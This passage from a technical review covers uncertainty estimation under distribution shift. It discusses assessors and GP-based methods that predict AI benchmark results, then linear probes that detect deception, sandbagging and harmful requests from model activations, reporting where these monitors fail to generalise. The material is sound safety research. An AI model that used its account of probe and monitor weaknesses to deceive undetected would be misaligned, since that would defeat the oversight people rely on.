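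Yu and colleagues also used risk-coverage curves to test how well eight of the detectors found bad predictions, regardless of which group a crystal belonged to. On a scale where random rejection scores 0 and rejecting the worst predictions first scores 1, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. These scores are modest, but better than would be expected from the AUROC values. An embedding that is poor at identifying nitrides can still give some indication of whether the prediction for a crystal is reliable.

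### What MOOD implies for GPs

None of the 15 detectors is a GP, but two are closely related to one mathematically. The first is a kernel density estimate, which the variance of a GP with an RBF kernel roughly mirrors. Its average AUROC was 0.518. The second, kernel principal component analysis, is more closely related. It uses a kernel to map the embeddings into a space with very many dimensions, finds the main directions in which the training data vary there, and measures how much of a new input lies outside those directions. If it kept every direction and didn't center the data, this leftover would equal the variance of a noise-free GP with the same kernel. Yu and colleagues kept 50 directions and used an RBF kernel with a length scale of 0.5, and the average AUROC was 0.512.

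A GP with a similar kernel would therefore probably have done badly too. But a user would normally fit the length scales to the training labels, which none of these detectors used. Fitting might give more weight to the features that matter for the prediction, so that the variance follows the errors more closely. But fitting might also give a very long length scale to the feature that changes, which would hide the shift. MOOD also didn't test networks trained with SNGP's distance limits.

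If a supervised probe fails because the embeddings are the same in both groups, no GP on those embeddings can succeed. But a probe can also fail when the embeddings differ, because a linear probe or a small network can miss a complicated pattern, and with few examples it can miss a simple one. The vibration frequency task averaged only 98 test crystals per group. With so few, the AUROC of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a true value of 0.55 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

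### Checking the embeddings before trusting the variance

A user with a batch of new inputs can run the same kind of probe without knowing any of their correct answers:

1. Take equal numbers of new inputs and old inputs that the network did not train on. Old training inputs would be a poor choice, because the classifier might learn to recognize what the network has memorized.
2. Compute the embeddings and train a logistic regression to separate old from new. Measure its AUROC on inputs left out of its training, for instance by dividing the data into five parts and testing on each part in turn.
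3. Shuffle the old and new labels 100 times and repeat the procedure, to see which scores arise by chance.
4. Train the same kind of classifier on simple descriptions of the inputs, such as Magpie descriptors, and compare.
5. Measure how well the GP's variance separates the same two groups.

The comparison points to different remedies:

| Classifier on embeddings | Other result | Likely meaning | Next step |
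|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | The variance also separates the groups | The GP detects this shift | Label a few new inputs to see whether the errors have grown |
| Succeeds | The variance does not separate them | The embeddings contain the shift but the kernel misses it | Try other length scales or another kernel |
| Fails | The classifier on simple descriptions succeeds | The network has probably discarded the difference | Use an earlier layer or another network, or add a second GP on the simple descriptions |
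| Fails | The classifier on simple descriptions also fails | The inputs may not have shifted, or both descriptions omit the change | Label a random sample, since the relation between inputs and answers may still have changed |

When the classifier detects a shift that the variance misses, it can also flag further inputs of the same kind. However, it may not detect other shifts, because it was trained on only this one.

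The AUROC can also be near 0.5 when a small group of the new inputs is very unusual. If 10% of the new inputs are completely different from the old ones and the rest are the same, even a perfect classifier reaches an AUROC of only 0.55. With a thousand inputs on each side, that would still be clear evidence of a difference, because the AUROC of a classifier that guesses has a standard deviation of about 0.013. Inspecting the new inputs that the classifier ranks as least like the old ones can reveal a small unusual group.

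## Predicting how AI models will do on new tests

Testing an AI model can take thousands of runs, and a person or another model has to grade each one. Predicting the results in advance would save much of this work. It could also help divert requests that a deployed model is likely to get wrong or answer unsafely. An **assessor** is a model that takes a test item as input and predicts whether a particular AI model will pass it, before that AI model has answered.

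Testing the AI model that the assessor was trained on with new items is usually a covariate shift, which may raise a GP's variance. Testing a new AI model on the old items is a concept shift, which does not show up in that variance.

### Rating what an item demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes test items with ratings that people can understand. Its collection, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The language model GPT-4o used written rubrics to rate each item on 18 scales from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess fails, which is 75% for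 a question with four options. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

The ratings describe the item alone, so a user can rate a new item without running the AI model on it. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the whole collection. For each one, they trained a random forest to predict success from the 19 numbers. They compared this assessor with a random forest that used the average of fixed vectors for the words in the item, and with an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to read the item and predict the result. Training took 4 seconds per AI model with the ratings and 300 hours with the fine-tuned model.

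The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Test items | Rated demands | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items held out | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks held out | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks held out | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On random held-out items, the ratings were better calibrated than the fine-tuned model but no better at ranking. Their advantage grew as the test items became less familiar. With whole benchmarks held out, the expected calibration error was 0.04 for the ratings and 0.12 for the fine-tuned model.

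### Why the ratings carried over better

Zhou and colleagues think that general scales make an assessor less likely to rely on features that lose their meaning on a new benchmark. A high rating for logical reasoning should mean much the same in a law exam as in a puzzle collection, and higher demands make success less likely on average. Words have no such stable link to difficulty. If "molecule" occurs mainly in an easy benchmark, an assessor may learn to treat it as a sign of success and then wrongly predict success on a hard chemistry test.

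An assessor can also score well just by recognizing which benchmark an item comes from. If an AI model passes 90% of the items in one benchmark and 50% in another of the same size, an assessor that gives every item its benchmark's pass rate has an AUROC of 0.74, although it can't distinguish two items from the same benchmark. When each benchmark is held out in turn, an assessor with no other information predicts the other benchmark's pass rate. It therefore ranks the two benchmarks in the wrong order, and its AUROC over all the items is 0.26. A similar effect may explain why the AUROC of the word embeddings fell below 0.5, and as low as 0.40 for GPT-4o.

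Predictions based on the ratings were still less accurate on new benchmarks, and Zhou and colleagues give two main reasons. The 20 benchmarks often have demands that don't overlap, so removing one can leave a gap in the training data. There were also too few very hard items to show where the strongest models fail, and too few very easy ones for the weakest. The loss was greatest for models that reason step by step before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on random held-out items to 0.71 on held-out benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83.

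They take the low calibration error as evidence that missing coverage is the main problem. This is plausible, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over many benchmarks. A GP with a Matérn kernel on the same 19 numbers would test the explanation more directly. If gaps in coverage are the cause, the GP's variance should be highest on the items where the assessor does worst.

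All 15 AI models are old, and the most capable, o1, already passed 84% of the items. Current models would probably pass nearly all of them, leaving few failures to learn from. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for items at level 5 and above, which could extend the scales without changing the existing ratings.

### Tendencies as well as abilities

Whether a model answers unsafely depends on its tendencies as well as its abilities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extended the rating method to such tendencies. More ability generally helps, but a model can have too much or too little of a tendency such as caution. Each item therefore gets a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the probability of success is proportional to

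σ(a(θ − l)) σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the strength of the model's tendency, a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, so both miss the best choice.

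Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and that abilities and tendencies together predicted it better than either alone. They studied risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. They pushed the models toward one extreme or the other, so the smaller differences that occur without such pressure may be harder to predict. None of the four tendencies directly measures how often a model gives harmful answers.

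### The share of items a user can accept

A user who has an assessor must still decide which items to give the AI model. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores each AI model together with its assessor. It uses a form of risk-coverage curve to find the largest share of items the user can give the model without exceeding a limit on the error rate.

Suppose an AI model passes 75% of 1,000 items, and the assessor divides them into 600 with a pass rate of 85% and 400 with a pass rate of 60%. A user who tolerates up to 20% errors can accept the 600 items, which have 15% errors. A user who tolerates only 10% can't accept either group, so the AI model is useless for this purpose unless it becomes more accurate or the assessor finds a group with at most 10% errors.

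Pacchiardi and colleagues used the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They combined four kinds of text features with three simple classifiers, making 12 assessors for each model. Most assessors ranked the items only slightly better or slightly worse than chance, and only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7. The share of acceptable items was fairly large for the best pairs of model and assessor when errors were limited to 20%, but it dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every assessor at limits below 5%. *PredictaBoard* also allows assessors that use the AI model's activations, but none of these 12 did.

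These scores are much lower than the 0.81 that word embeddings reached on ADeLe, perhaps because MMLU-Pro is a single benchmark, so an assessor cannot improve its predictions by recognizing which benchmark an item comes from.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested the assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, after training them only on MMLU-Pro. The acceptable shares were smaller and different pairs performed best, so results on familiar items again did not reliably predict which pair would be best.

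### Active testing

Often the user wants only the AI model's average score on a benchmark. The simplest way to estimate it is to test the model on a random sample of items. If the true failure rate is 20%, a sample of 100 items gives a standard error of 4 percentage points. Active testing is meant to reduce this error by choosing informative items.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a second language model, called a surrogate, to predict the correct answers in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. Items on which the tested model's predicted loss is large are more likely to be selected for testing. Results from items that were more likely to be selected then get less weight, which removes the bias toward hard items. The surrogate learned from a few examples in its prompt and needed no further training. It could also be smaller than the tested model, as when a 7-billion-parameter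 version of Llama 2 helped evaluate the 70-billion-parameter version.

In Berrada and colleagues' main comparison, active testing reduced squared error by a median of 32%. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random labels, so this reduction is equivalent to having about one and a half times as many labels. The method did poorly in one case, which they traced to incorrect labels in the benchmark. They also devised a way to estimate the error from a single run, but its 95% intervals were somewhat too narrow, containing the true error 88% of the time.

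With this method, a bad surrogate makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. A user could instead have a predictor fill in results for the untested items and average them with the measured results. This can be far more precise if the predictor is good, but the predictor's errors enter the estimate directly.

### How ProEval uses a Gaussian process

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a method from Google DeepMind, fill in the untested results with a GP. They score each item 1 if the AI model fails and 0 if it succeeds. The GP learns its prior from the scores of N earlier models on the same items:

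1. The prior mean for each item is the share of earlier models that failed it.
2. The kernel for two items is the covariance of their scores across the earlier models. It is high if the same models tend to fail both.
3. The program chooses an item, runs the new model on it, and updates the predictions for all the other items.
4. The estimated failure rate is the average of the predictions over the whole benchmark.

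This kernel is a linear kernel on fixed features, which Huang and colleagues call score features. An item's score features are the earlier models' scores on it minus their average, divided by √(N − 1). They don't use the item's text.

Estimating an average or an integral from a few values of a function with a GP is called **Bayesian quadrature**. It also gives a variance for the average. With M items in the benchmark, this variance is

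(1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where k is the posterior covariance after the tests so far. The next item to test is the one that reduces this variance most. If c(x) is the average covariance between item x and all M items, testing x reduces the variance by

c(x)² / (k(x, x) + s²)

Testing a good item therefore makes the predictions for many other items much more certain. The variance doesn't depend on the results, so the program can choose a whole batch of items before running the new model.

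Because a new benchmark has no earlier scores, Huang and colleagues apply a Matérn kernel to an embedding of each item's text, so the GP predicts similar results for items with similar wording. They either use the embedding directly or first transform it with a small network trained on older results.

### A benchmark with three items

Suppose four earlier models took a test with a hard, a medium and an easy item, with 1 for a failure:

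| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prior means are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the expected failure rate of a new model is 0.5. The variances of the three scores are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25. The medium item has a covariance of 0.17 with each of the others, and the hard and easy items have a covariance of 0.08. The average therefore has a variance of 0.185 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

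With the noise set to zero for simplicity, testing the medium item reduces this variance to 0.037, while testing either of the others reduces it only to 0.074. The program therefore chooses the medium item. If the new model fails it, the predictions become 1 for the hard item and 0.5 for the easy one, and the estimated failure rate rises to 0.83. These are the averages for the two earlier models that failed the medium item. If the new model passes, the predictions become 0.5 for the hard item and 0 for the easy one, and the estimated failure rate falls to 0.17.

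Suppose the new model fails the medium item but would pass the other two. Its true failure rate is 0.33, but the estimate is 0.83. The stated standard deviation is 0.19, the same as it would be for a model that follows the usual pattern.

Another weakness appears if we add a fourth item that all the earlier models passed. Its features are all zero, so the linear kernel gives it no variance and there is no reason to test it. The program will always count it as a pass. On a safety test, the program would therefore miss a new model's failure on an item that every earlier model passed.

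### Results on reasoning and knowledge tests

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 16 models from four companies. They let it run each model on 1% of a benchmark, which was between 7 and 20 items. Four of the benchmarks test reasoning, and one tests knowledge of law. The table gives the errors in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Random sample | GP with score features | GP with raw embeddings | GP with tuned embeddings |
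|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| SVAMP (math) | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| StrategyQA (everyday facts) | 6.2 | 1.1 | 12.8 | 2.2 |
| GQA (images) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 7.9 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 |

Score features gave the lowest error of the four methods on every benchmark. Raw embeddings did worse than a random sample on four of the five benchmarks, and tuned embeddings did worse on three. Similarity in wording was therefore much less useful for prediction than the scores of earlier models.

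The errors for random samples are averages over five runs, while each GP error comes from a single run and may be low by luck. The full set of models provides better evidence, with score features giving a lower error than random sampling in 67 of the 78 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Results on safety benchmarks

The four safety benchmarks contain material such as user requests, online comments and generated images, with human judgments of whether it is toxic or unsafe. The AI models acted as judges, and a failure was a disagreement with the human label. These benchmarks therefore measure whether a model recognizes unsafe material. A model may recognize it well and still produce it when asked. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the errors in percentage points were:

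| Benchmark | Random sample | GP with score features | GP with raw embeddings | GP with tuned embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 9.9 |
| Jigsaw | 5.3 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| DICES | 10.0 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| DIVE | 10.8 | 0.2 | 11.7 | 3.4 |

Across all models, score features gave a lower error than random sampling in 49 of 62 combinations, somewhat less often than on the other benchmarks. They did so for all 16 models on ToxicChat, but for only 11 on DICES. For Gemini 3 Flash on DICES, the error was 18.4 points with score features and 6.0 with random sampling.

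The ToxicChat result is less impressive than it looks, because the tables suggest that every model disagreed with the human labels on about 4% to 6% of the items. Averaging the earlier models' failure rates would therefore predict each new model's rate to within about 1.5 points, without running the new model. Huang and colleagues don't include this baseline, so it is unclear how much the chosen items improved the predictions.

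A predictor that estimates the average accurately can also still miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous answers to three of 1,500 requests, a prediction of zero is off by only 0.2 percentage points.

### The saving of 8 to 65 times

Huang and colleagues report that the method needs 8 to 65 times fewer items than other methods to come within one percentage point of the true failure rate. This comparison covers one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four benchmarks, only one of which (Jigsaw) concerns safety. With score features, one or two items were often enough.

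The count is the smallest number of items at which the error is at most one point. An estimate can come that close by chance and then get worse as more items are added. On three of the four benchmarks, the error with score features was 1.3 to 1.6 points at the 1% budget of 13 to 20 items, so some estimates that came within a point early probably didn't stay there. Users don't know the true rate, so they can't tell when the estimate is within a point of it.

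The user would have to rely on the variance of the average for that, but Huang and colleagues don't report testing whether this variance is the right size. They also don't report how often the true failure rate fell inside the GP's interval, whereas Berrada and colleagues did report this kind of check for active testing.

### Searching for failures

The same GP can help find items that the new model is likely to fail. The program keeps the items whose predicted score, plus a chosen multiple of its standard deviation, reaches a threshold. It then tests the one with the highest variance. This avoids testing many near-copies of a known failure, because each result lowers the variance of similar items.

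A language model then reads several items that the GP predicts will cause failures and writes new ones like them. To keep the new items varied, the program picks a topic for each. It favors topics that have produced failures before, but sometimes picks others.

When the program chose from existing items using raw embeddings, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the StrategyQA questions and 30% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 17% and 7% of random ones. On newly written math problems, the model failed 31% when the writer had guidance on topics and likely failures, and 7% when the writer had none. But on new StrategyQA-style questions, it failed slightly fewer with the same kind of guidance (26%) than without any (30%). With guidance on likely failures alone, it failed 40%.

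According to the ICML 2026 lay summary of *ProEval*, the method finds up to five times more hidden flaws and safety issues than normal testing. But Huang and colleagues tested the search only on math and everyday reasoning, so how well it finds unsafe answers is unknown.

### When a new model is unlike the others

The method assumes that all the models' score patterns come from one Gaussian process prior. Huang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, estimating the prior from earlier models doesn't bias the result and adds only a limited error. The proof requires many more earlier models than tested items. The experiments don't meet this condition, since they use at most 15 earlier models and budgets of up to 20 items, so the evidence for the method comes from its measured errors.

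Estimates can be far off when the assumption fails, as they were for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. On GSM8K, the estimate from score features was off by 29.8 points, while random samples of the same size were off by 6.3 on average. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, the error was 11.6 points with score features and 7.6 with random sampling. Huang and colleagues also built priors from only two earlier models, and on GSM8K a bad pair could give an error a hundred times that of a good pair.

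A variance alarm can't detect this problem. As in the three-item example, Gemma 3 12B gets the same error bar as a model that fits the pattern perfectly, as long as the earlier models and tested items are the same.

### Abstaining when there are too few similar models

Huang and colleagues therefore add a rule that does use the new model's results. They compare its item-by-item scores on other benchmarks with those of the earlier models, cluster the models, and build the prior only from the new model's cluster. If that cluster contains fewer than three earlier models, the program gives no estimate.

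Grouping models can, in principle, separate two that answer the same items differently, which a variance alarm can't do. One grouping, based on SVAMP scores, put Gemma 3 12B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 32B outside the main cluster. This was a useful warning for the first two, which had the large prediction errors on GSM8K. Qwen3 32B was a false alarm, because its error there was 1.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random sampling.

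A larger test covered 78 combinations of model and benchmark. The rule withheld 17 estimates, and the average error of the rest was 2.7 points, compared with 3.9 when the program always gave an estimate. The 17 withheld estimates therefore had an average error of about 8.2 points, roughly three times that of the others.

It is less clear that the rule picked out unusual models. The withheld estimates used a prior from only one or two earlier models, which would be poor even for an ordinary model. When Huang and colleagues skipped the clustering and used all the earlier models, the average error over all 78 cases was 2.8 points. If that simpler method did as well as clustering on the 61 accepted cases, its average error on the 17 withheld cases was only about 2.9 points. The rule may therefore have mostly removed errors that the clustering caused.

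Another rule in the same study provides better evidence. It always bases the prior on all the earlier models, but gives an estimate only if at least one earlier model's item-by-item scores have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the new model's. The average error was 1.7 points for the 36 accepted cases, which implies about 3.7 for the 42 rejected ones. A shortage of earlier models can't explain the difference, because the prior used all of them in both groups. Comparing results seems to reveal when a prior is unsuitable, but this rule withheld more than half of the estimates.

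Both rules need the new model's results on other tests. A developer may already have these for a new version of an existing model, but a user with a completely new model has to run those tests first. A model can also resemble the others on those tests and differ only on the new one. For example, extra training might make a model answer dangerous chemistry questions without changing its math scores. The program would still find many similar models and give a confident estimate of the new model's safety based on them, even though they refuse such questions.

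A small random sample from the new benchmark guards against both problems because it doesn't depend on the earlier models. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, 13 random items would usually have been enough to show that the GP's estimate was badly wrong. Detecting smaller errors would require more items, and a user looking for rare unsafe answers would need a very large sample or a targeted search.

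## Detecting deception and misuse from a model's activations

While a language model processes a text, its layers compute thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is lying or whether a request is harmful. To train a deception probe, a researcher runs honest and deceptive answers through the frozen model, records the activations at one layer, and averages them over each answer. Logistic regression then chooses weights w and a constant b for the formula

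P(deceptive) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of averaged activations and σ is the logistic function. A misuse probe learns in the same way from harmful and harmless requests. Both are fixed-feature predictors, because training changes only w and b. They need little extra computation, since a deployed model computes its activations anyway.

A probe can also learn the wording of its training examples rather than whether a request is dangerous. If most of the harmful examples begin with "How to" and few of the harmless ones do, those two words predict the label well. On new data, that correlation may disappear or even reverse, as in the sign-flip example.

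### Harmful requests from other datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained misuse probes on the last-layer activations of seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training requests came from one collection, Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either of two others, which makes 14 probes. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among them:

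| Test requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Held-out requests from the training collections | 98.8% to 100% |
| Dolly (all harmless) | 79.2% to 95.2% |
| HarmBench (all harmful) | 0% to 30.5% |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 0.4% to 43.4% |

Each unfamiliar collection contains only one kind of request, so these figures depend on the threshold for flagging a request, and a lower threshold would catch more harmful ones. But at the threshold used, the probe did worse than random flagging in 9 of the 14 cases, because it flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones.

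Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute the failures to the phrasing of the training requests and to certain alarming words. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on familiar data, so the collections were easy to tell apart by vocabulary. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests, but at most 17% when GPT-4o changed the phrasing as well. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of ordinary questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

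When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the language models whether requests were harmful, each was right at least 96.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that the probes overlooked information in their features, because the probes used activations from the request alone, and a model may work out whether a request is harmful only when a question requires it.

### Lies of a different kind

Deception probes have a similar problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model receives an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by the opening words of a factual statement, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. The probe can't rely on the statement's wording, which is the same under both instructions, but it may learn to recognize the instruction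 rather than an intention to deceive.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on the model Gemma 2 9B. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own answers:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
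|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on small samples from three datasets | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen with the test labels | 0.797 |

A universal probe gained 0.032, and probes matched to the type of deception gained 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, since the best of many probes on a test set scores well partly by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On synthetic data with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. But a user who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect can't pick the matching probe.

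The activations did contain the necessary information. On nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. The original probe, however, scored 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

A change of topic seems to affect probes much less than a change in the form of the deception. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers, but all the lies followed one template, so the probe may have recognized the template. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes on two unfamiliar datasets. Four scored above 0.95 on the first, which resembled the training data in having identical answers after different instructions. The best of the five scored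 0.706 on the second, a set of role-playing scenarios in which the answers themselves were honest or deceptive.

### Training on varied styles

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether more varied training data would help. The probes learned from answers to 1,000 factual questions, which four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters had answered under honest and deceptive instructions. AUROC was at least 0.998 on familiar data. When the models answered in eight unfamiliar writing styles, the average fell to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the largest. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four:

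| Model | Plain training, first test | Plain training, second test | Varied training, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.49 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Varied training brought AUROC to about 0.98 on styles the probe had never seen. But for the largest model, the second test used a different layer, where plain training already gave 0.921, so most of the recovery from 0.49 came with the change of layer. Kumar selected that layer during the varied training, so the extra styles may have helped mainly by showing which layer to use.

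It is also unclear whether these probes detect lies. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labeled deceptive were correct, because the model had failed to follow the instruction to lie. The probes identified these as easily as the real lies. They seem to detect that the model has been told to lie, which may not help with a model that deceives without being told to.

Transfer between datasets remained poor. On the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.46 on role-play and 0.15 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. One of Kumar's tables lists the average over all six transfers as 0.42 and another lists it as 0.60, but either would be far too low for a reliable monitor. The probes with varied training were tested only on new styles, not on new kinds of deception.

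*Did you lie?* (2026) provides stronger evidence that lies told on instruction are easy to detect. It tested four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. The study also used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict their answers, and every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on them. A language model that read these models' written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study had favored models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

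### Choosing the directions that transfer

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain a usable signal, because it weights the wrong directions in activation space. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-playing deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

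They first found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. They then added directions one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved AUROC on labeled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came from the role-playing data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 directions on average, and the resulting probes did nearly as well as probes trained on the new datasets.

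Without labels from the new dataset, this search is impossible. Yoo and Skapars therefore showed a language model the training texts with the highest and lowest values along each direction, and asked it to rate how well the direction would carry over. They kept the 19 directions with the best ratings:

| Features | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
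| 19 directions chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Directions chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap on the first dataset but only 25% on the second. On the third, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Directions with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full set, so a user can't use the weights to find the ones that transfer well. All these results come from one model, one layer and one training dataset.

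### Features that cause the answer

Another way to choose features is by their effect on the model's output. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, did this to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. In one task, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. A correct method compares the price with each limit and combines the results.

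To find the activations that carry such an intermediate result, Huang, Tao and colleagues copied activations from one input to another and checked whether the answer changed as the method predicts. Their best predictor, called counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

1. Run the model on a new input and record its answer, along with the activations that should carry the intermediate result.
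2. Insert those activations while the model processes several familiar inputs that it normally answers correctly.
3. Check whether the answers change in the way the method predicts. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the answer to the new input is correct.

The table gives the AUROC on four of the ten shifts they tested. The two probes are the same kind of classifier on different features:

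| Shift | Output probability | Probe on the last token | Probe on causal features | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price question, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Choosing between two names, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Factual question, new language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Following an instruction, longer input | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |

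Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten shifts. Causal features also helped the ordinary probe on some tasks, but barely helped on others, where the last token already contained the relevant result. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) also studied predictions of correct answers, and found that raw activations did well on familiar data while more structured features were more robust on new data.

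Neither study tested deception. To apply counterfactual simulation to lies, a researcher would need to know how a model produces a lie and which activations carry the intermediate steps. Yoo and Skapars used example texts to describe their directions, but didn't test whether changing the activations along those directions changes the model's behavior.

### Gaussian process probes

A linear probe gives a probability but no indication of how much evidence supports it. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, replaced the single classifier with a probability distribution over many possible classifiers. Let g(a) be the probability that an input with activations a has a positive label. Before any examples arrive, it follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1:

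g(a) ~ Beta(ε, ε)

If ε is below 1, g(a) is probably close to 0 or 1, which suits labels that are rarely ambiguous. If ε is 1, all values are equally likely, and if it is above 1, values near 0.5 are more likely. A positive example at a changes the distribution there to Beta(ε + s, ε), and a negative one changes it to Beta(ε, ε + s), where s is the strength of one example. Wang, Ku and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and s = 5 in their tests.

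These rules apply only at the example itself. To spread the information to similar inputs, the method uses two latent GPs, which are GPs for quantities that nobody observes directly. One, f₁, represents evidence for a positive label, and the other, f₂, evidence for a negative one. They determine the probability through

g(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f₁(a) − f₂(a))))

This works because a Beta-distributed variable equals t₁/(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are independent Gamma-distributed variables, and a normal distribution can approximate the logarithm of each. A positive example acts as a high, fairly precise measurement of f₁ and a very noisy measurement of f₂ at its prior mean. The standard GP formulas then give the posterior directly.

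Both GPs use a cosine kernel:

k(a, a′) = v (a · a′ + 1) / √((‖a‖² + 1)(‖a′‖² + 1)), with v = log(1 + 1/ε)

This is v times the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations, after adding a 1 to the end of each. The kernel therefore responds mainly to the direction of the activations and hardly to their size. Suppose there are only two activations and the only training example is a positive one at (3, 0). With the same ε and s, the prior variance of f₁ − f₂ is 4.80, and the posterior is:

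| New activations | Probability of a positive label | Variance of f₁ − f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 98% | 1.37 |
| (30, 0) | 98% | 1.64 |
| (0, 10) | 52% | 4.79 |
| (−3, 0) | 6% | 2.60 |

The variance is high in directions perpendicular to the training example. But activations in the same direction as the example and ten times as large get almost the same variance as the example, so an alarm based on variance would probably miss them. A single positive example also makes the opposite direction look negative, although no data support this.

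### Ignorance and ambiguity

Wang, Ku and colleagues measure epistemic and noise uncertainty separately:

- **Episteme** is the amount of knowledge about g(a), measured as the negative entropy of its distribution. It is low when the probe has seen few relevant examples.
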